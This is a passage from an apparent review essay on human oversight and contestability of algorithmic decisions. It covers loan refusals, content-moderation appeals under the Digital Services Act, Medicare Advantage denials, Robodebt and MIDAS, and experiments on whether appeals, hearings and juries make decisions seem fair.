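Defenders of human oversight reply that much of Green's evidence comes from reviewers who lacked what they needed to review well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective if the reviewer has enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and the right intentions. An employee with twenty seconds per block and a daily target lacks most of these. Online workers who saw five facts about a defendant had little of the relevant information, while Allegheny's call workers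 had plenty and did better.

This reply is convincing about why review often fails, but it doesn't show that good conditions are enough to make it work. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had authority, training and information that the algorithm lacked, and some still did worse than it did, so review needs testing even under good conditions.

Green proposes that before an agency may use an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence. Green and the defenders of oversight therefore disagree less about whether people should be involved than about what should happen when nobody has checked whether they help. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm in that case, whereas most current laws would if the reviewer has the right powers and training.

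A company could run such a test fairly cheaply by mixing blocks it already knows are right or wrong into a reviewer's queue, as Valve could have done with its jurors. An employee may meet every requirement in Articles 14 and 26 and still lift more correct blocks than wrong ones, as the imaginary reviewer with a 60% hit rate did once the software's error rate fell to 5%. If so, the company could require stronger evidence for an override, give the employee better information, or send only disputed blocks for review.

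## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who can't find out what went wrong. Suppose Nadia, who earns €3,000 a month, applies for a loan and the bank's software refuses it. The bank's records show her paying €1,200 a month on existing debts, which is 40% of her income and above the software's limit of 35%. But €300 of that is for a car loan she finished repaying in the spring. She actually pays €900, or 30%, so the software would have approved her loan if the records had been correct.

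### Explanation, recourse and contestation

An explanation gives the reason for a decision, such as "your debt payments are too high for your income". Recourse is advice on what to change to succeed next time. Nadia might be advised to earn €430 a month more, which would bring her €1,200 debt payments down to 35% of her income. Contestation means showing that the decision was wrong, which Nadia could do with a letter from the car lender. The explanation and the advice both describe the software accurately, but Nadia can't tell from either that the bank's records are out of date. She might spend a year looking for better-paid work when she already qualifies for the loan.

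Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat recourse, which assumes that the decision was right, as the counterpart of contestation, which starts from the suspicion that it was wrong. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the two also depend on different facts. Good advice on recourse concerns things people can change, such as their savings, but a challenge may depend on things they can't, such as their age or sex. Whether a bank should be using its decision software at all is a separate question, which experts have to settle by looking at the software's overall record.

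Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Bank statements showing no car payments since April might get the case reviewed, while the lender's letter should be enough to overturn the decision.

### What an interface has to show

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) derived the steps of a challenge from 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most of the submissions came from companies and academics, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect from an appeal than of what the public wants. Submitters asked for a clear process, but none described how it would work on a screen.

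Nadia first has to learn that the bank has made a decision and that software was involved. The notice should give the result, the software's part in it, the deadline for objecting and a link for doing so. People often don't know that software was involved. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and heard that residents may be unaware that an algorithm helped to decide their case. Notices also often fail to explain how to object. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision and run into difficulties. These users often got no instructions on how to appeal, and some complained of never getting an answer.

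Next, Nadia needs to see the reasons and the data behind them. The screen should list each debt with its amount, source and date, along with the resulting percentage and the bank's limit. Amsterdam's system for parking fines comes close. Camera cars scan number plates, and if a driver hasn't paid within five minutes, a person checks four photographs for an innocent explanation, such as unloading. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on a website that shows them the photographs, so they can see whether the camera misread the plate. Loan refusals are usually less helpful. American lenders must name the factors behind a refusal, but an applicant who reads "high debt-to-income ratio" can't check how the lender calculated it, as Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation*.

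The form should then suggest possible grounds for objection, such as wrong data, missing information, unequal treatment or an unreasonable rule. If it offers only "my details are wrong", it will work for Nadia but not for someone who objects to the rule. Even with a good form, people may not recognise which facts matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who knows their own habits best but needs a doctor to ask about the relevant ones.

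When Nadia adds evidence, the form should list the documents that would settle the point and confirm that the reviewer will see them. The letter has no effect if the reviewer only reruns the software on the old record. Many people also need help at this stage. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) used interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals and found that people's ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and third parties. One Dutch service objects to parking fines on drivers' behalf for free.

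The screen should also show who will review the case and by when, whether that person made the original decision, and whether they can reverse it. Lyons and colleagues found requests for a human or independent reviewer in many of the submissions they read. A bank employee can reverse the refusal quickly but may be inclined to defend it, while a court is independent but slow and expensive. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends both a separate appeals unit inside the company and an outside body for people who remain dissatisfied.

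Finally, the answer should say whether the reviewer accepted the letter, what has changed in the record and what the new decision is. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits a mistake but doesn't correct its file. Nadia might then get this loan but be refused the next one because of the same mistake.

Stewart sorts failed challenges into five types: people get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence to check them against, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face reviewers who have no clear standards, or win and see nothing change. Most research and regulation has focused on the first type.

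### What proves that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability mathematically. Let y be 1 if Nadia would repay the loan and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the true probability that someone with Nadia's details, x, would repay. The bank wants to lend to people whose probability is above a threshold τ, say 80%. It knows neither y nor p, so it relies on its software's estimate, p̂, and on the details in its records, x̃.

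| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Ideal | y = 1 |
| Best possible from the true details | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ |

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the ideal one and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the best possible one. If Nadia's true details imply an 85% chance of repayment, the refusal is epistemically contestable, but nobody can know yet whether it is also normatively contestable.

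These definitions cover when a decision is wrong, but not whether anyone can show that it is. Nadia's refusal would count as contestable even if the bank kept its records secret. Freiesleben and colleagues also take the bank's aims as given, so under their definitions an applicant who thinks the 80% threshold is too strict has no grounds for a challenge. They deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

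Common explanation methods do little to prove that a particular decision was wrong. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. LIME shows roughly how each detail raised or lowered the estimate for people similar to the applicant. Anchors finds a few details that are almost enough by themselves to determine the outcome. In an example based on German credit records, a model refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the larger request. The inconsistency therefore shows that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but doesn't prove that the refusal itself was wrong.

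The logic is sound, but the example probably makes such oddities look more common than they are, because its model was right about only 68% of applicants in a test. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. An error nearby might also still be enough to trigger a review, which is all Huang and Grote require.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that the decision used wrong data. If Nadia proves that the payments are €900 and the software approves the corrected application, the bank can refuse it only by doubting its own software.

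Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and two models that are equally accurate overall may disagree about one person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse Nadia and 40 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore put the probability of a wrong decision at 40% or more. But that is the probability before the bank picks a model. Once it has picked one that refuses, the refusal may well be right and the 40 models that approve her wrong. The result still depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case but doesn't prove that Nadia should get the loan.

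The remaining kind, overruling evidence, consists of relevant facts that the software never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the bank makes the best possible predictions from it. This holds in general only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank with an 80% threshold has 100 applicants who each seem 85% likely to repay. It approves them all, and on average 15 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are 75% likely to repay and the other 50 are 95% likely. The bank now refuses the first 50, of whom an average of 37.5 would have repaid, and approves the rest, of whom an average of 2.5 default. The expected number of wrong decisions rises from 15 to 40.

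More evidence improves decisions by the bank's standards, but it can also mean refusing more people who would have repaid. The bank may still be better off, since a high threshold makes sense if a default costs it much more than a lost customer. Applicants also tend to submit only the evidence that helps them, so the reviewer doesn't see the rest.

### Errors outside the model

The mistake in Nadia's case was in the bank's records, so even a perfect model would have refused the loan. Huang and Grote use a similar case, a mortgage refused over a wrong debt-to-income ratio, to show that counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find such mistakes. Many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. "You would have been approved with a ratio of 35%" would alert Nadia, because she can work out that her real ratio is 30%. "You would have been approved with €430 more income" is just as true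 but gives no hint of the error. The bank chooses which explanation to send and may prefer one that doesn't expose its mistake.

Huang and Grote propose fixing wrong data by showing applicants their records and asking them to confirm that the records are correct. This takes little effort and would have solved Nadia's problem, but they go too far in saying it guarantees that the bank will find every such error. People click through long forms without reading them. They also can't notice that the bank used the wrong formula for the ratio unless the form shows them the result.

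Counterfactuals are more useful for detecting discrimination. "You would have been approved if you were a man" is strong evidence that something is wrong. But a model might still refuse Nadia if only her sex or only her ethnicity were changed on the application, and approve her only if both were. With two characteristics there are three combinations of changes to test, and with five there are 31.

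A model may also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain too little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body, and could argue that the pattern doesn't apply. Huang and Grote acknowledge that few people would know enough medicine to make this argument. The argument could also be wrong, since thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue. A reviewer therefore needs enough knowledge to notice when a non-expert's plausible objection is mistaken.

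Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the software. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

### A right to test the software

Stewart would make testing a right. Within 30 days of the refusal, Nadia could request access to a test version of the model that made it, then enter up to 50 altered applications and see each one's score and ranking. Entering €900 instead of €1,200 would turn the refusal into an approval. Nadia could also change details that shouldn't matter, such as a first name or whether the form states income by the month or the year.

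A large difference would be a ground for appeal, and the bank would have to justify it. Stewart suggests counting a difference as large if it reverses the outcome or moves the applicant's ranking by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if the applicant is close to the threshold. Three or more smaller effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also count.

Stewart analysed 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart accepts that this doesn't show that evidence causes success, partly because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove.

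Stewart's classification of the cases is also a problem. Borderline cases counted as having partial access to evidence if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, and as having none if their claims remained general, so strong cases were more likely to count as having access. One researcher did all the coding, and the numbers are inconsistent. The 1 in 11 figure is given as 1 in 13 elsewhere in the paper, and a case about LinkedIn's salary estimates appears both with and without access to evidence. A better argument for the right to test is that Nadia can't check a score without some way of reproducing it.

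The proposed rules might give almost everyone a ground for appeal. Stewart estimates that about 8% of altered applications would exceed a limit of 20 percentile points, and a limit of 15 would catch more. If each applicant had 50 independent tests, each with an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, 98% of applicants would find at least one large difference. Appeals correct errors efficiently when people with good cases are more likely to appeal, and a ground that nearly everyone has wouldn't make that more likely.

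Applicants could also use the tests to find out which lies would work. Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a model with dozens of inputs. That is probably true, but a dishonest applicant needs only one successful lie. Someone who knew the lowest acceptable income to within a €5,000 range could narrow it to within €10 in nine queries by halving the range each time. The bank can check payslips, but other details are harder to verify. Stewart also suggests a limit of ten queries a month across all applications, which would make an honest applicant wait months to use all 50. For fraud detection, where the temptation to probe the system is greater, Stewart would allow access only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

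The bank could cheat as well, by making its software behave better in tests than in real decisions, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and mandatory logs that show whether the software behaves differently in tests and in real decisions.

Testing also carries privacy risks, because answers to enough queries can reveal sensitive information from the data a model learned from. Huang and Grote point out that protections against this work only if the number of queries is limited, so better privacy gives applicants less chance of finding an error. Comparing Nadia's application with those of similar people who got loans would provide useful evidence, but it could expose those people's finances.

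Stewart expects the cost of handling requests to test a model to be modest because few people use similar rights. Americans make about 8 million credit-record disputes a year, or one for every 25 people who use credit, and each costs about $5 to $10 to handle. Such requests might be more common if they often led to a successful appeal.

### Why appeals seldom expose a faulty rule

Suppose the car lender always reports repaid loans six months late, and this causes Nadia's bank to refuse loans to 1,000 people a year. If 5% of them appeal and the bank divides the 50 appeals evenly among 25 reviewers, each reviewer sees two. The reviewers remove the repaid debts and approve the loans, but the 950 people who didn't appeal are still refused, and no reviewer has much reason to suspect a pattern.

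A bad rule is even harder to detect when the data are correct. If the software marks down everyone who has changed jobs twice in three years, a reviewer who checks whether it applied the rule properly will find that it did. The applicant sees only their own case. Civil servants whom Alfrink and colleagues interviewed said that residents likewise notice how a system affects them but have trouble seeing its general faults.

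Alfrink and colleagues made a two-minute film to show how objections could change a system as well as single decisions. In the film, camera cars look for rubbish in the street and direct the collection lorries. Residents feel watched, lose things that the software mistook for rubbish, or see rubbish pile up because the software's predictions are out of date. They read an explanation, contact the city through a channel built into the system, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the cars with their purpose and discards personal data, has a person check the pictures before anyone collects the items, and retrains the software regularly.

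The film shows what a contestable system might look like, but nobody built these cars, so it doesn't show whether the system would work. The civil servants who watched it saw several obstacles, including that Amsterdam had no direct way to pass residents' complaints into the system its software developers used, and no way to use complaints to retrain its models.

They also worried about what they called reporting inequality. People in wealthy neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service as a result, so a system that changed with every objection might serve them even better. Others replied that a change prompted by one person's complaint could still be worthwhile if it helped most residents.

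### Challenging decisions as a group

Some of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied called for class actions, on the grounds that AI is more likely to harm people as members of a group and that a joint case costs each person less. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of real disputes, finds that challenges often begin with harm to one person and then widen to the system's design and the organisation behind it.

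*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that single reports can reveal a new kind of harm, but that people can act on them only once someone has pooled them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Gradu and colleagues pool reports using a sequential test, which weighs the evidence again each time a report arrives.

In a simple version of the test, suppose 10% of the bank's refused applicants had borrowed from the car lender. If they have no special problem, they should make about 10% of the complaints. The test compares this with the possibility that they make 20%. The score starts at 1, doubles after each complaint from one of them (20/10) and is multiplied by about 0.89 after any other complaint (80/90). Raising an alarm when the score reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the test runs.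 If 14 of the first 70 complaints come from the car lender's customers, the score is about 22, enough to raise the alarm. Checking 100 groups at once would require a score of 2,000 for the same protection, which would take about 170 complaints if the car lender's customers kept making 20% of them.

Dai and colleagues tried their method on real data, including mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original discoveries. The method depends on assumptions about who reports, so unequal reporting can mislead it, just as it can mislead a city council.

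Group challenges may also conflict with measures against gaming. Stewart wants people to share test results so that they can find patterns, but also wants software to flag cases where, for example, 100 applicants submit the same series of altered applications. A tenants' union or consumer group would do the same thing to check whether a bank treats certain names differently. Regulators could avoid this conflict by registering such groups in advance.

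The bank could also find the late reports itself by counting the reasons for its reversals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends publishing combined figures on how challenges have changed outcomes and rules. If the bank's figures showed 50 reversals involving the same car lender, the cause would be fairly obvious. But reviewers would have to record why they reversed each refusal, including which lender's data was wrong.

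## Do appeals correct mistakes, and do people find them fair?

Users in the EU have contested about 165 million moderation decisions by online platforms, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. The European Commission published these figures in February 2026 (reported in Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, offers several routes of appeal. Under Article 20, a large platform must let people complain to it free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and it can't leave the ruling on a complaint to software alone. Under Article 21, people can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. They can also sue. Someone who reports a post can use the first two routes if the platform leaves the post up, so the person appealing isn't always the person who posted it.

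A 30% success rate makes complaining worthwhile, but it isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions, because people contest only a small share of the billions that platforms make. Many of the uncontested decisions probably removed spam, whose senders had little reason to object. The platforms also ruled on the complaints about their own decisions.

### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. It handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, and its reviewers are experts, not volunteers. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act*.

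Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the outcomes of the 10,285 disputes the centre had decided by the end of that period.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewers saw the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewers saw the content | 1,193 | 12% |
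| Overturned by default because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The organisation's headline figure, that it disagreed with platforms 59% of the time, counts only the cases its reviewers could examine. Users won the rest by default, which brings their wins to 88% of all cases decided. Neither figure shows how often the platforms were wrong. That could be anywhere from 17% of all cases decided, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

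Defaults have become more common. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) covers its first ten months and records more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of them against the platform. About two-thirds of those were defaults, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, so defaults made up about half of all decisions, compared with 72% in the later period.

The 59% also depends on who brought the cases. Reviewers overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one, and 35% of account suspensions. About half of the cases they examined concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases. A group that looks for clear examples of hate speech will tend to win, even if the platform handles ordinary reports well. People challenging the removal of their own post or account won slightly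 less than half the time.

Winning may not change anything, because platforms don't have to follow these decisions. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Individual users have sometimes done better. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules required. Meta restored it in March 2026.

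People with suspended accounts had the least chance of a proper review. Meta supplied the content needed for a review in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. In most of the other disputes, the most users could get was a default decision in their favour, which Meta was free to ignore.

### Four in five appeals succeed, but few people appeal

Appeals succeed even more often in American health insurance. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health insurance for older and disabled people, and doctors often need the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers wholly or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7%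 of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

The reviewers in these cases aren't lay people. When an insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor with suitable expertise who took no part in that decision must reconsider it. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

Appeals changed about 306,000 refusals, or 9.6% of the total. Most of the rest were never challenged, and reviewers upheld the others. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the challenged ones, insurers wrongly refused about 2.6 million requests. The true number is probably much lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win.

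A random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anybody had appealed. Doctors and coding experts found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below 80%, though it still means many people went without treatment they were entitled to.

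The choice of which refusals to appeal probably explains much of the difference. Appeals can also succeed because the doctor sends a record that was missing from the first request. Such a reversal corrects the outcome but does not show that the insurer misjudged the information it had.

KFF's figures combine refusals by people and by software. The best-known dispute over an algorithm concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of using it to cut off care. The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90%, because 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool determines what it covers. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, the 90% figure is based on a very small and probably unusual group of patients.

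A low reversal rate can be just as misleading. It might mean that the first decisions were good, that reviewers approved them without checking them, or that people with strong cases gave up before anyone heard them.

### Who gets as far as an appeal?

Users can only appeal to an outside body if they know it exists, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that none of the platforms it covers tells them clearly enough. TikTok said in August 2025 that it expected to improve its notices by the end of the year, but didn't answer a follow-up in December. Pinterest users brought only eight eligible disputes in about seven months.

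People who find the right appeals body may still send it a dispute it can't consider. Nearly half of all disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible, either because they concerned something it doesn't cover, such as a hacked account, or because they lacked necessary information. Of more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, only about 5,000 were within its scope.

Language is another obstacle. The form comes in seven languages, while the EU has 24 official ones. It is in neither Lithuanian nor Slovak, but Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Slovakia's rank may be partly due to digiQ, a Slovak association that submitted disputes about hate speech and won 84% of those that reviewers examined. Its staff know the procedure and can use what they learn from one case in the next. Most people appeal once, about their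 own account, and have to learn the procedure as they go.

Income probably matters too, even when an appeal is free. Somebody with two jobs has less time to collect documents, and a patient whose clinic has staff to argue with insurers is more likely to appeal than one whose doctor has to do it after work. Stakes also matter, since an influencer who lives on advertising has a strong reason to persist with a complaint that another user would drop. Reversals therefore go disproportionately to people with time, help or a lot at stake, who aren't necessarily those who suffered the most errors.

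### When people had to prove the software wrong

A person who appeals normally has to show that the decision was wrong. This is reasonable if most decisions are right and people have the evidence to challenge the wrong ones. Australia and Michigan put the same burden on people when the systems making the decisions were faulty.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If it got no satisfactory answer, it could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and demand money back.

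Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The method was bound to produce errors for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

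Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes several years old. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

Some people did appeal and win. In several cases in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings for those individuals. It didn't take the cases to the next level, where the tribunal would normally have published its reasons, and it went on using averages until November 2019. The tribunal had identified the fault within two years, but the department was not obliged to apply the rulings to everyone else.

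Michigan's MIDAS, whose fully automated fraud findings were wrong 93% of the time, gave people even less chance to respond. Between 2013 and 2015 it sent questionnaires to people it flagged, often through online accounts they had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or wages, after the appeal deadline had passed. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

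Both systems treated silence as a reason to believe the software. Michigan's error rate was 93%. If unanswered accusations were wrong about as often as the rest, dropping all of them would have been a mistake in about 7% of cases, while upholding them was a mistake in about 93%. At Appeals Centre Europe, a platform that sends no evidence loses. The user may have deserved the ban, but at least the party that loses is the one that holds the records and didn't produce them.

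### Does a chance to object make a decision feel fairer?

Whether people find an appeal fair is a separate question from how many errors it corrects, and most of the evidence comes from experiments with imaginary decisions. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation. They asked people how fair and trustworthy the decision was, whether anyone was accountable for it, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with having no appeal.

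The written appeals suggest why. Some participants argued that the decision was wrong, but others objected to the use of software, to inconsistent rules or to content moderation itself, and reviewing one post again can't resolve those objections.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an automated loan process, varying whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this as a sign that merely having a human overseer may not be enough.

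How fair people find a decision seems to depend on what the human does. In the loan experiment, a person checked only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. In a later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes. They then asked 223 online participants about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI sent warning letters itself. In the other, it flagged suspicious addresses and a civil servant decided whether to send a letter. Participants rated the second version about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

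They also considered the civil servant and AI together more able, more honest and more caring than the AI alone. However, both average ratings for benevolence were negative on a scale from −3 to +3, at −1.68 for the AI and −0.49 for the combination. Ratings of ability and integrity predicted how fair people found the process, but benevolence had no significant additional effect when Yurrita and colleagues accounted for the other two.

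The participants read about a civil servant who would use independent judgement. They could not know whether a real civil servant would do so, or would correct any of the AI's mistakes.

### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing matters when a computer decides the case. Each of 1,710 Americans read about a man, John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

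A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The table shows how much each feature changed the procedure's average fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The benefit of a hearing was not significantly smaller when the judge was an algorithm. In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both would still be rated fairer than the algorithm.

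Chen and colleagues also tried to find out why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the feeling that John had been able to put his case accounted for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test, but they fit the holiday rental study, where competence also mattered more than kindness. If people mainly want a human because they expect fewer mistakes, their preference could weaken as they see software make fewer mistakes than people do.

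### Would people rather face a jury of users?

A jury of fellow users might seem fairer than a company employee or a machine, because its members don't work for the platform. Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang built two such juries for content moderation in *Digital Juries* (2020). In one, jurors voted without seeing each other's votes, and in the other they discussed the case first. Participants considered the juries procedurally fairer than platforms' usual moderation, but disagreed about whether a platform should have to obey the verdicts or only consider them.

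Two years later, a study that Zhang co-wrote had a less favourable result. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score with a 20-point range.

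Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries didn't differ significantly from algorithms or contractors, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest difference. When participants compared all four directly, 41% trusted the experts most and 28% trusted juries most. Just over half thought the algorithm was the most impartial, and 36% thought the jury was the least impartial.

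Pan and colleagues assigned the outcomes at random, so the experts' advantage can't have come from better decisions. Participants were responding to the word "expert" and a short description. Some worried that jurors would impose their own opinions (30%) or that nobody would vet them properly (26%). But 42% also said in some form that a group is more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator, which favors juries as well as expert panels.

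Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it. The score was about 7.4 points higher when they completely agreed than when they completely disagreed. Each step up the five-point agreement scale raised the score slightly more than replacing a jury with experts did. Pan and colleagues deliberately picked posts that divided people, so agreement may matter less in routine cases. But platforms most need a process that the losing side will accept when posts are divisive.

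The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Fan and Zhang's participants had served on a jury and compared it with ordinary moderation, while most of Pan and colleagues' participants had probably never seen one in use. People who serve may learn that jurors take more care than they expected, or they may just like the process more because they had a say in it. Neither study shows whether users accept a decision against them more readily from a jury than from software.

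### Can a process feel fair without correcting anything?

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans to rate methods of making public decisions about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Each person rated the fairness and likely accuracy of one method in all three settings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
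|---|---|---|
| An official without software | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who sees the software's analysis and always does their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the software and only sometimes checks | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The participants liked careful review best, but they rated an official who usually just followed the software about as fair as one who did all the work, and significantly fairer than the software alone. An organisation could therefore improve its reputation for fairness a little by employing reviewers who usually just follow the software. The Amsterdam court that ruled against Uber looked for evidence of what the company's employees had actually done, which people reading a description of a process can't do.

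Hearings carry a similar risk, because they might persuade somebody to stop fighting a wrong decision. In Chen and colleagues' stories, John lost every time, but a hearing made his treatment seem fairer. People who find a procedure fair are more likely to accept the result, which is useful if the decision was right. If MIDAS had included a polite hearing but kept the same error rate, it would have harmed nearly as many people and perhaps met less resistance.

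Users can also win and still be dissatisfied. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from frustrated users who formally won their disputes through a default decision, without anyone examining their case. Many presumably still have no account. Real users can see whether an appeal changes anything, which may make them harder to satisfy than study participants who read about one for a few minutes.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that accuracy isn't enough either. A system may perform well and still provoke resistance if the people subject to it can't see who made the rules or get a credible review of a decision. Court-like appeals can make a platform's use of its power less arbitrary, but they don't justify a private company having that power over public debate. Some participants in Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment raised much the same objection in their appeals.

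For the argument from dignity, Chen and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that legal procedures show respect by treating people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". On this view, a benefits agency owes someone a hearing before it accuses them of fraud, even if the hearing doesn't improve the decision or the person comes away angry.

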